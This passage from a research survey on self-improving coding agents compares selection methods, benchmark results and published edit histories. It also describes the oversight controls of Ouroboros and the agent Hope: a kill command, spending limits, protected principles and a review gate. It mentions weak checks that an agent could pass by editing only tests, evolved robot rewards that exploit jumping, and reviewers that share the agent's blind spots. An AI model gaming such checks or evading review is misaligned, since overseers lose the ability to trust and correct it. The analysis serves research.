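Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. This form assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end. Since CMP depends on edits that nobody has made yet, the system has to estimate it from the results so far. It adds up all the tests that the agent and its descendants have taken:

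estimate(a) = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade.

In the following invented example, each agent has attempted ten tasks. A and B are edited versions of the starting agent, A1 and A2 are edited versions of A, and B1 and B2 are edited versions of B.

| Agent | Own result | Clade result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4/10 | 33/70 | 47% |
| A | 7/10 | 12/30 | 40% |
| A1 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 30% |
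| A2 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 20% |
| B | 5/10 | 17/30 | 57% |
| B1 | 6/10 | 6/10 | 60% |
| B2 | 6/10 | 6/10 | 60% |

A loop that always edits the top scorer would edit A for a third time, although both earlier edits made it worse. A falls to fifth by the clade estimate, behind B1, B2, B and the starting agent.

The estimate in this example also differs from CMP as defined. CMP uses the best agent in the clade, which includes the ancestor. If A really solves 70% of tasks, its CMP is at least 70%, but the pooled average is only 40%. The system reduces this gap by giving more tests to agents that are doing well. If A attempted 40 more tasks and solved 28, its clade estimate would rise to 40/70, or 57%.

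The system uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to edit, rather than always taking the one with the highest estimate. For each agent, it draws a random number from a probability distribution based on the clade's passes and failures, then edits the agent with the highest draw. Agents with few results get a fair chance because their distributions are wide. If A and B were the only choices, A would still be chosen about one time in ten early in the search. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, so the system chooses agents with lower estimates less often near the end.

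The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks immediately. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates testing from creating agents, and can test any agent in the tree, one task at a time. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the clade estimate predicts better than an agent's own score by removing the agent's own results from the estimate, and the entire branch containing its best descendant. The correlation with the best descendant's score was then 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. These figures, like the earlier ones, give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the SWE-bench figure falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44, while the Polyglot figure rises to 0.87. Each correlation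 also comes from a different search tree. A parent and child often have the same best descendant, so there are fewer independent cases than agents.

### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a program with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem needs several conditions:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
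- The search for proofs costs nothing, and each edit uses exactly one unit of a known budget.
- The machine's axioms include full knowledge of the utility function.

In this setting, the machine must continue from either the current agent or its newest edited version. Every later agent will descend from the one it chooses, so each option's CMP is exactly the expected reward of choosing it, and the option with the higher CMP is the optimal choice.

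The theorem applies only to true CMP values. It puts no bound on the error from estimating them with pooled test results, and its conditions leave out resource use that Schmidhuber's original machine had to account for. The working system's edits are not guaranteed to be improvements.

### Results of the Huxley-Gödel Machine

In the main comparison, each method had 800 task runs and the same starting agent, which solved 40.0% of the 60 SWE-bench Verified problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7%, only two problems more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1% and SICA reached 25.4%. The ranking could be due to chance, because the leads are small and each method has only one reported score per benchmark.

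The savings in computing time are much larger. The Polyglot search took 347 CPU-hours, compared with 2,385 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 572 for SICA. Some of the savings come from running edits and tests in parallel, which does not depend on the rule for choosing agents.

A longer search used 8,000 task runs across all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 mini as the base model. The agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues had used these problems to choose the agent, so they also tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 problems. On the 207 that are not in SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, about two thirds of the gain on the original problems.

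The paper's subtitle calls this "human-level" agent development, meaning that the evolved scaffold matches scaffolds designed by people, not that the agent matches human programmers. With GPT-5 mini, the hand-built SWE-agent solved one problem fewer than the evolved agent, or 39.6% of the 207. With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 57.3% of all 300 problems, just ahead of the best officially checked entry at 56.7%. That entry used Claude 4 Sonnet, so the two agents differ in both scaffold and model.

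### Making the editing procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a fixed prompt to diagnose failures and propose edits. It also benefits from being tested on programming tasks, since editing its own code is programming too. An agent that gets better at reviewing research papers would not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit its own editing procedure. Each version combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can modify both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. The base model, tasks and evaluator stay fixed. In the main experiments, so does the rule for choosing which earlier versions to build on.

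The extra freedom in Hyperagents brought no advantage on coding. In five runs of 80 rounds each, the median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on 50 Polyglot tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 38.0% and 30.7%, but Hyperagents achieved a similar gain without instructions written specially for coding.

The next experiment combined two other kinds of work. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected an AI paper. The other was to write reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward. On the final test, they had to write one that made the robot raise its torso as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs:

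| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every edit | 0.0% | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, coding instructions | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 59.0% | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 63.0% | 0.348 |

On the robot test, the hand-made reward measures torso height, and a robot trained on it learns to stand as tall as it can. The evolved agents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, which raises the torso higher.

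The paper-review figures exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. One later version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent can score about 50% just by giving the same valid answer every time. The gain in judgment is closer to 20 points than to 71. The version with a fixed meta agent had a median of zero, which means at least three of its five runs ended without usable answers. Its failure may have more to do with output formatting than with reviewing. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant on either task.

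### Does the learned procedure work on new tasks?

Zhang and colleagues tested the meta agents separately by moving them to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They chose one agent to transfer from each earlier run, based on how much its descendants had improved on it, with less credit for improvements that came many edits later. This criterion is similar to clade metaproductivity.

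Each meta agent then had 50 rounds to improve a task agent, and could not edit itself. The measure, called improvement@50, is the test score of the best resulting task agent minus the score of the one it started with. Since both parts of an agent can be old or new, there are four combinations:

| | Original task agent | Transferred task agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Transferred meta agent | 0.62 | 0.63 |

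Nearly all the benefit comes from the transferred meta agent, which had acquired a record of past scores and a memory for its conclusions that the original meta agent lacked. Both meta agents start from the same task agent, so this comparison is better evidence than a rising task score that the meta agent became better at making improvements.

The task agents again started at zero because of formatting, so part of the 0.62 comes from fixing the formatting, which the original meta agent failed to do. What the earlier runs had learned mainly saved time, as the advantage fades in longer runs. When the meta agents could edit themselves and had 200 rounds, transferred agents reached 64.0% and the original agent 61.0%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

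Other comparisons of this kind can show no difference. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a test of two agents in the role of improver, one discovered by a search and one engineered by people. Each had three runs from the same starting point, and they finished at 0.780 and 0.782.

A good improver should also produce fewer bad versions. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) measured this by averaging the scores of every version, including failures, that a coding run produced over 40 generations. The median run averaged 17.0% with Hyperagents and 29.5% when a learned predictor of an edit's effects guided the changes. Hyperagents improved almost as much, to 29.25%, when it revised each draft once without the predictor. Using both the predictor and the revision step raised the average to 36.5%.

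Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule began as random choice, and in all five runs the agents replaced it with formulas that favor versions with high scores and few children, a standard idea in search algorithms. The average over the two kinds of test task was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with a fixed, human-designed rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, and they give no reason to think the agents' rules were better than the human-designed one.

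### Comparing failures before making an edit

A loop can also get more from the test results it already has. In the Huxley and Darwin systems, each edit responds to one failed task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley system's rules for choosing agents but add two kinds of edit, with names borrowed from genetics:

| Kind of edit | Evidence given to the agent |
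|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | Its record of one failed task |
| Reaction-norm mutation | Its records of two tasks, at least one of them failed |
| Cross-lineage hybridization | Its record of a failed task and another agent's record of the same task |

In the last kind, the other agent comes from a different branch of the tree and may have solved the task. The failing agent reads both records, looks for a useful difference in behavior and writes its own version rather than having the system copy the other agent's code. To make such comparisons possible, the system is more likely to assign tasks that some agent has already failed, which gives different branches more tasks in common without extra tests.

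Two records could be better than one, as a small example shows. Suppose a task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of them faulty. If the editor's only information is that the task failed, it has a one-in-five chance of picking the faulty part. If a second failed task shares only the faulty part and one other with the first, comparing the two leaves two candidates, and the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it assumes that the comparison is sound. If the two failures have different causes, comparing them could lead the editor to change the wrong part.

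With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it also works with another model. Both results are on Polyglot, so they do not show how well the edits work on other kinds of task.

### ELITE, which keeps edits without running benchmark tasks

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluate-and-select" for any loop that relies on task results to decide which agents to develop. They include two further systems in this group. SIFT, by Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, reduces the number of tests by having a language model compare proposed edits and rank them. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, by Iacob and colleagues, changes both the agents and the evaluation criteria during the search.

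Their own system, ELITE, runs no benchmark tasks during the search. It repeats this procedure for ten generations:

1. The model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits. It writes seven proposals, each with a specific weakness in the current code, a way to fix it and conditions that the finished edit must meet.
2. Seven copies of the agent each implement one proposal, all starting from the same code.
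3. A script rejects any copy that is unchanged, doesn't compile, can't load its tools or has edits outside the permitted files.
4. The agent reviews a summary of all seven edits, reads one to three of the most promising in full and judges which ideas work together. It then writes a new version from the original code that combines them.
5. A stricter script runs the new version through short artificial scenarios. It checks, for example, that every tool call gets a matching result and that the agent stops within a set number of calls. If the new version fails, the loop keeps the old one.

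One copy had changed the shell tool to report whether a command failed, and another had changed it to read long output without getting stuck, but neither could do both. After step 4 merged them, the tool returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct error code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent. The two rivals received results from 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks during the search. After the search, all three took the same 60 tasks, plus 50 from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from Polyglot that had played no part in it. The scores are averages of three complete runs:

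| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 70.9% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 72.8% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 76.1% |

ELITE came close to its rivals on Pro and did better on both transfer tests, where their scores barely changed or fell slightly. On SWE-bench Verified, ELITE's worst run scored 72% and the best run of either rival scored 68%, so the ranking is fairly reliable for these 50 problems. But half of the problems come from the Django project and half from Sphinx, so the gap could be different on other software.

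With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again led on the transfer tests. Both rivals also improved on SWE-bench Verified, from 48% to 54%, while ELITE reached 56.7%. On Polyglot, the Huxley machine rose from 50% to 58% and ELITE to 61.3%. The rivals had only one run each with this model.

Skipping the tests also saves money. The DeepSeek search cost about $8 and took 4.9 hours, compared with $45 and 43.2 hours for the Darwin machine and $30 and 15.7 hours for the Huxley machine. The differences in time depend partly on how many processes each system ran at once. The Darwin and Huxley searches were both short. The Darwin machine attempted only about 25 edits in its 810 task runs, far fewer than in the original 80-round experiment.

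### Where ELITE's gains came from

After one DeepSeek run had finished, Ren and colleagues tested its intermediate versions. The first accepted update raised the score on Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the remaining generations added only 5 points. Six of the seven separate copies behind that first update scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so several different edits could have produced most of the gain. The seventh scored 3.3%. The starting agent was probably easy to improve, because it could change an existing file only by replacing all of it.

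Only five of the ten generations changed the agent, and two of those updates lowered its score. ELITE could not detect these drops because it checks only that the agent runs properly.

ELITE also improved a better starting agent, mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5. Its score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70% to 78% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72% to 78% on Polyglot.

To find out which steps mattered, Ren and colleagues changed or removed them one at a time:

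| Version | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELITE (3 runs) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 76.1% |
| No mechanical checks (3 runs) | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 52.0% |
| One proposal, no merging | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 69.9% |
| Seven proposals implemented together | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 72.1% |
| No structured proposals | 85.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 71.0% |
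| Model picks one of seven copies | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| Model ranks the copies in pairs, as in SIFT | 85.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 67.7% |
| Best score on 30 Pro tasks picks the copy | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

The mechanical checks made by far the largest difference. Without them, the average fell to 52.0%, more than 10 points below the starting agent. ELITE has no archive, so if it accepts a broken agent, that agent has to make the next edit. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined, the final check stopped two faulty versions, one that put tool messages in the wrong order and one that exceeded the limit on calls. The earlier check was less useful in that run, where it rejected seven copies, six of them by mistake.

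The other rows are weaker evidence, because every version except the first two had only one run. Full ELITE's Polyglot scores ranged from 68% to 72% over three runs, and a less stable version could vary more. The SIFT-style ranking's 46% may be the result of one bad run, and it does not measure SIFT itself.

These results also show that an agent can get better at programming through a loop that, like yoyo's, accepts edits without benchmark scores. But ELITE compares seven implementations before each update, and its main experiments start from an agent with obvious weaknesses. The results provide no evidence that yoyo's edits still help after it has already made many.

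### How far to trust a score used for selection

The comparison on Pro favors the other systems over ELITE because they were scored on the same 60 tasks that guided their searches. Their scores are therefore biased upward by choosing the best of many versions and by any edits that help only on those tasks. ELITE's score has neither problem, so its deficit of 1 to 3 points is not evidence that benchmark feedback produces a better agent.

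Some of the rivals' gain on Pro may have been real, even though they did not improve on the transfer tests. ELITE received no Pro results, yet it gained 25.6 points on Pro, compared with 9.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. A better scaffold could evidently help more on the Pro tasks than on the others.

The most direct test of selection is Ren and colleagues' comparison of two ELITE variants. Both made seven copies and kept one, but one variant had a model choose by reading the code, while the other chose by score on 30 Pro tasks. In single runs, choosing by score gave a result 8.4 points higher on Pro, the benchmark used for selection, but both variants averaged 66.0% on the two transfer tests.

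Retraining a model instead of editing its scaffold has similar results. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined models fine-tuned for SWE-bench and found little or no consistent gain on other coding tests. Several of the models became much worse on other tasks.

Gains from selecting edits by score sometimes transfer to new problems. The Huxley machine kept about two thirds of its gain on the unseen problems in SWE-bench Lite, and the Darwin machine's SWE-bench agent also improved on Polyglot. The longer Huxley search used 500 tasks rather than 60, which may have made it harder for edits that suit only a few tasks to succeed. The new problems were also similar to the old ones. No experiment here varies only the number of tasks, so its effect on transfer is untested.

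A score can still be useful for deciding which agent to edit next, where a wrong choice wastes one edit. But the selection score is an unreliable measure of how much the agent has improved, and the error can be large. The paper-review experiment with Hyperagents avoided this problem by dividing 300 papers into three equal groups. The agents saw their results on the first group, the loop used the second to choose which agents to edit and to pick the final one, and the researchers kept the third for the final test.

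## What the edits contain

A benchmark score measures how many tasks an edited agent solves, but not what the edits changed. Several projects have published the edits themselves, either line by line or as lists of updates. The survey by Ren and colleagues divides a scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and many of the edits fit one of these four parts. The table below uses narrower classes and adds two more, one for user-facing features and one for changes to the improvement procedure.

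| Kind of edit | Example | System |
|---|---|---|
| File viewing and editing | Replace one string instead of the whole file | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Code search | Parse the code to find where it defines a name | SICA |
| Running commands and tests | Report whether a shell command failed | ELITE |
| Context management | Summarize old messages when the conversation gets too long | Darwin Gödel Machine |
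| Retries and choosing among attempts | Make several attempts and keep the one that does best on tests | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Memory | Store the variables that a robot simulator accepts | Hyperagents |
| Self-review | Reread the finished work and remove stray files | ELITE |
| Prompts | Replace an instruction to be rigorous with a checklist and decision rules | Hyperagents |
| User-facing features | Display the answer while the model is still producing it | yoyo |
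| Improvement procedure | Keep a record of how earlier versions scored | Hyperagents |

### Two edit histories

Six edits separate the starting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench experiment from the best one. Zhang and colleagues published the code of all six:

1. The agent checks its finished work and tries again, up to three attempts in total, if it has changed nothing or only tests.
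2. The command for viewing a file accepts a range of lines.
3. A string-replacement command takes the place of the command that overwrote whole files.
4. When the conversation exceeds the context window, the agent summarizes everything except the last two messages and continues.
5. The agent collects up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each and has a model choose the best.
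6. Each new attempt starts with the earlier solutions and their test results. The model now chooses only when solutions have tied on the tests.

The code has weaknesses that do not show up in the agent's score. The first edit recognizes a test only if its path starts with "tests/" or "test_" or ends in "_test.py". This works for Django and Sphinx, the projects behind the first 60 tasks, because both keep their tests in a top-level folder. Astropy keeps its tests in folders inside the package, so the agent could change nothing but tests in Astropy and still pass the check. The fourth edit has the model summarize most of a conversation that was already too long, so that request may fail too. If it does, the agent keeps only the first message and the last two.

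In the Polyglot experiment, one edit added commands to the file editor for replacing a string, inserting text and undoing a change. A later edit made the insert command put text after the chosen line instead of before it. Because line numbers start at 1, the command could no longer add text above the first line of a file. This later edit is in the history of the best Polyglot agent, so a high-scoring agent can inherit a fault along with improvements.

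The same idea can also work well or badly depending on how it is implemented. Two versions in the SWE-bench experiment were meant to let the agent change part of a file. One kept the old command and added options for editing by line number or by matching text, and it solved 23.3% of its tasks. The other replaced the command with string replacement and solved 40.5%. A text edit in the first version changes every match in the file, while the second makes an edit only if the text occurs exactly once, which prevents accidental changes elsewhere. The comparison is rough, because the second version was given a longer test and the two may have differed in other ways.

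SICA's edits cover a narrower range. Of the 14 updates that Robeyns and colleagues list, ten concern file editing and four concern code search. The first was a "smart editor" that chooses among ways of changing a file. Later updates cleaned up its inputs, added checks on its results and twice shortened the report it gives the model after an edit.

The search tools developed in a similar way. SICA first added a fast text search, then a tool that parses Python code to find definitions. A third update used text search to find candidates and parsing to confirm them, and a fourth limited the parsing to the relevant parts of each file.

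A published log shows how SICA tested one of its edits, a tool for summarizing changes. A helper agent ran the whole edited agent, but the command failed after two minutes. The helper then tested the new tool by itself. The tool worked, and the main agent submitted the edit, although this test did not show that the complete agent could use the tool.

### One edit from diagnosis to effect

When a command finishes, it returns an exit status, a number that is zero for success and usually nonzero for failure. By the sixth generation of one ELITE run, the agent's shell tool gave the model a command's printed output but not its exit status, so the model had no direct sign that a command had failed if it printed nothing. The tool also timed out when a command printed a very large amount of text.

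ELITE's model found both faults by reading the agent's source code, without any records of failed tasks. Two copies of the agent implemented the two fixes separately.

One patch extracts the exit status and adds a line such as "Exit code: 7" to the text the model receives. The other reads the output in pieces while the command is still running. A command pauses when its output fills a fixed-size buffer that no program is emptying, which probably explains the timeouts.

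The agent then wrote a new version with both fixes. Ren and colleagues tested all four versions of the tool without calling the model. They used one command that fails silently with status 7 and another that prints 100,000 lines before failing with the same status. Each had three seconds to finish.

| Version | Silent failure | 100,000 lines, then failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | No exit status | Timed out |
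| Exit-status patch | Status 7 | Timed out |
| Output patch | No exit status | All lines, no exit status |
| Merged version | Status 7 | All lines and status 7 |

The merged tool does what both proposals intended. Nobody measured this edit's effect on benchmark tasks separately, so it is unclear whether it helped the agent solve more problems. Returning all the output could overflow the model's context window unless other code shortens it, since the 100,000 lines in the test contain about 590,000 characters. The agent had accepted three updates before this one, so the timeout may have come from one of its own earlier edits.

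In the same run, the agent merged the main ideas of 25 of the 41 eligible proposals into seven versions. Two of these failed the final check and were never adopted.

Merging sometimes corrected a proposal. In a run with Qwen-3.7-Plus, one copy had changed string replacement to accept text that was merely similar. When Ren and colleagues asked that version to replace "timeout_s", which was not in the file, it replaced "timeout_ms" instead. The merged version accepts a near match only if the sole difference is in spaces at the ends of lines. It also checks new Python and JSON files for syntax errors and reports them, but it leaves the faulty files in place.

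Two other ELITE edits have recorded effects on real tasks. One makes the agent review its work before finishing. During this review on a problem from the forum software NodeBB, the agent removed three database files, totaling 15,710 lines, that it had accidentally left in its solution. The solution passed the benchmark's tests, but no one tested it with the files still in place, so it might have passed without the review.

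The other edit chooses which tests to run by finding those that refer to the changed code. On a problem from the web browser qutebrowser, it selected 2 of 176 test files. The agent ran the 141 tests in those files and all of them passed. Its solution also passed the benchmark's tests.

### What an agent proposes after finishing a task

A tool can work correctly and still make no difference to later work. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, tested this with /retro, a set of instructions that asks an agent to review a finished session and propose changes to its scaffold. Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, first worked on 30 problems from SWE-bench Verified. It then reviewed each session and made 125 proposals in total:

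| Proposed change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 38 | Run a style checker before each commit |
| Pointer to something in the project | 24 | Name the project's test command |
| Instruction | 21 | Write a failing test before fixing a bug |
| Stored or accessible information | 20 | List the tests that already fail |
| Tool or setting | 12 | Print one line for each failed test |
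| No change to the scaffold | 10 | Use the edit tool instead of a script |

Of the 125 proposals, 101 responded to something that had happened in the session. Another 19 relied on general ideas about good practice, and 18 of those recommended automatic style checks. The /retro instructions treat a lack of automatic checks as a problem to report, so the agent was partly repeating its prompt. Only 9 of the 38 automatic checks could have reported a failure in the test environment. Nearly all the others needed missing tools or would run only on a commit, and the sessions included no commits.

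Treude and Baltes then made the main decisions, choosing which proposals to implement, picking the later problems and judging the results. Claude Code implemented 24 proposals, and 11 of them produced changes that the researchers could test on another problem from the same project. They also tested one change they had written themselves from another of the agent's proposals.

For each test, the researchers chose a problem where the fault the change addressed was known to occur. They then ran five new sessions with the change and five without it. This choice of problem favors the changes, because many ordinary problems would not involve the fault. Even so, in five of the 13 tests, the fault occurred in at most one of the five sessions without the change. In another test, the agent never used the change, which was the only one the researchers had written.

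In the other seven tests, Treude and Baltes counted how many sessions still did the work that the change was meant to prevent. For the SymPy test command, that work was trying to use pytest, a test program that was not installed. In the other six, it was running tests on the unedited code to check whether a failure already existed.

| Project and change | Sessions without the change | Sessions with it |
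|---|---|---|
| SymPy: name the test command | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy: list three failing tests | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy: repair a data file and compare failures with a list | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sphinx: list two failing tests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sphinx: a second list of two failing tests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SymPy: list failing tests in two packages | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| pytest: list three failing tests | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

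The agent consulted the stored information in all of these sessions, so the failures did not happen because it forgot to look. The two changes that eliminated the extra work covered exactly what came up later. The lists that made no difference were accurate, but the later sessions ran into failing tests that weren't on them. Treude and Baltes acknowledge that seven cases are too few to prove that coverage explains the results.

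Some changes gave the agent more work. One of the Sphinx lists told the agent to assume its own edits had caused any failure not on the list. On an unrelated problem, four of five sessions with the list ran the comparison it was meant to make unnecessary, while no session without the list did. The median session time rose from 82 to 245 seconds. The SymPy change also told the agent to run style checks, and the median time there rose from 88 to 156 seconds even though the agent no longer tried to use pytest. None of the changes consistently improved the share of problems solved.

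A stored fact is safer if the agent also records where it applies. According to Zhou and colleagues, the HarnessFix method saves each repair with the conditions under which it does and does not apply.

### How the goal affects the edits

SICA is the clearest example of an agent whose edits varied with its tasks. Its main set of tasks included a test of file editing and a test of finding definitions in code, and all 14 updates concerned one of those two skills. When Robeyns and colleagues gave it competition math and science questions instead, the agent added a symbolic calculator and several ways of checking mathematical answers.

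Both of the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments produced edits that added string replacement and repeated attempts, which help with almost any programming task. Other edits were suited to the particular benchmark, such as a Polyglot edit that made the agent read test results differently for Python, JavaScript and Rust.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which agents made different edits for two kinds of work, reviewing papers and designing robot rewards. For paper review, the agents developed a sequence of steps with checklists and explicit acceptance criteria. For robot rewards, they built up notes on the simulator, including its valid variables and how to scale rewards. These notes eliminated the errors that had kept many early reward functions from running.

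yoyo's goal is to become a product that developers would choose, and its early journal entries are largely about features for a person at a keyboard, such as streaming output and permission prompts. None of the edits behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's two best agents adds anything of this kind, and its benchmarks would not have rewarded it. The systems also use different models and starting code, so the goal is not the only possible reason for the difference.

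### How much is new

Most of the documented edits give an agent something that human-built agents already had. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, this is partly by design, because Zhang and colleagues started with a very simple agent to make improvement easy to demonstrate. The description of its editing tool stated that "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported", so an agent could find the missing feature by reading its own code.

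The editor that the Polyglot experiment produced includes commands called view, create, str_replace, insert and undo_edit. Anthropic's text-editing tool for Claude, released in October 2024, had commands with the same five names. The model that wrote the editor was the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released alongside that tool, so it was probably reproducing a design it knew.

Other edits also use techniques that people had already developed. Zhang and colleagues themselves list memory and self-reflection among the techniques from hand-built agents. ELITE's edit selects tests according to which code has changed, as software engineers have long done. Robeyns and colleagues report that one of their main difficulties was getting SICA to propose ideas that were both original and feasible.

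The way a loop filters its proposed edits may further reduce their originality. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model used to screen edits can keep selecting familiar ones and discard the unusual branches that an archive is supposed to preserve.

Edits such as string replacement can be useful without being original. But a loop that mainly restores standard features should gain less when it starts from an agent that already has them. ELITE's results are consistent with this, since its gain on SWE-bench Pro was less than half as large when it started from mini-swe-agent as when it started from the simpler agent. This is only weak support, because the two experiments used different models and the better starting agent had less room to improve.

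The least standard material in these edits is facts about a particular project, such as the notes on the robot simulator or the name of SymPy's test command. The designer of a general-purpose agent could not have included every such fact in advance. Storing them is an old technique, but the agent can collect them for whatever project it is working on. The SymPy example shows that one such line can change what an agent does in later sessions.

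This judgment rests on published examples, because no one has systematically compared a large set of self-edits with the features of human-built agents. Many of the examples come from the highest-scoring versions, so they may leave out unusual ideas that failed their first test. Those ideas would be in the full archives, if the loop kept them.

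## Records of agents that modified themselves for months

Two agents, yoyo and Hope, have public records of editing themselves for months while people were using them. Both started in late February 2026. Hope is a long-running copy of Ouroboros that talks to the public. Benchmark searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, by contrast, stop after a set number of rounds, and nobody relies on the agent while they run.

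### How Ouroboros controls its own edits

Razzhigaev and colleagues divide Ouroboros into a launcher, which the agent does not edit, and a repository, which it does. Two controls are outside the repository, so a bad edit there should leave both working. The first is the /panic command. When the operator sends it, the supervising program recognizes it before the agent receives the message, and shuts down the agent and every process the agent has started. The second is a spending limit, which the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise.

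A change can begin in two ways. In "free evolution", the agent's task is to improve itself. It inspects its code, chooses a change and makes it, and finishing one such task can schedule the next. Other changes begin when ordinary work or a conversation exposes a fault. The agent records the type of error and a proposed repair, then decides whether to start a maintenance task.

Users can suggest changes, but the agent chooses which to pursue. A public message cannot directly trigger a commit, a restart or a shell command, but it can lead the agent to make an edit, which takes effect only if it passes review.

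The constitution is a document of numbered principles, five of which form a protected core. These five cover the agent's freedom to act, the continuity of its memory, the repair of whole classes of error, the review of its edits, and its freedom to rewrite itself. The agent may change its code, prompts and identity profile, but it may not delete or demote the core principles or use its freedom to act to justify bypassing review. The operator can always stop the agent, replace it or restore an earlier version. The software rereads the constitution from disk on every pass through the task loop, and the reviewers judge proposed edits against it.

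A written principle works only if the model follows it, so code enforces some of the rules. For example, the agent's ordinary file tools cannot write to the files that govern it.

The commit gate starts with mechanical checks, including one on the size of the code. The software then computes a fingerprint that ties the review to one exact set of changes. Several language models review those changes, and if too few of them return a verdict, the edit cannot get a clean pass. Another reviewer can examine how the edit affects the whole repository, but only if the owner has selected the "max" context mode. Helper agents can write code in separate copies of the repository, but only the main agent can commit it.

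Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may have the same blind spots as the agent. If they do, a panel of several models may catch few faults that a single model would miss. The paper does not report a test that used planted faults to measure how many the panel catches.

### Hope's first 161 days

Hope communicates by web chat, voice, Telegram, Discord, X, website comments and email. All seven channels feed one message log, so they share a single memory. These are its figures up to 6 August 2026:

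| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Commits that changed the agent itself | 1,085 |
| Share of commits written by the agent | 94.2% |
| Reviewed attempts to edit itself | 1,522 |
| Recent share of reviews that blocked the edit | 63.5% |
| Size of the code | 175,755 lines |
| Stored memory | 227 MB |
| Model costs | $110,600 |
| People who interacted with it | about 3,600 |
| Public messages handled | 222,474 |

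The agent made about seven self-modification commits a day, and its models cost about $690 a day, or roughly $100 per commit. The average edit cost less than that, because the total bill also covers all the conversations, including more than 45,000 turns in voice calls. The paper doesn't separate the two costs.

The 94.2% figure is based on who wrote the code, so a commit counts as the agent's own even if a user found the fault and suggested the repair.

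The block rate is harder to interpret. Reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent attempts, but the paper does not define "recent". If every commit came from one of the 1,522 reviewed attempts, 71% of attempts succeeded over the whole period. Reviewers may have become stricter, or the edits may have become worse or more ambitious. The counts of commits and attempts may also cover different things, since restoring an earlier version needs no new review.

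An agent may also revise a blocked edit rather than abandon it. Any change to an edit cancels its earlier review, so an edit that passes on the third try probably adds two blocks to the total. The figure does show that the reviewers don't approve everything, but finding out how many of the rejected edits deserved rejection would require an independent review.

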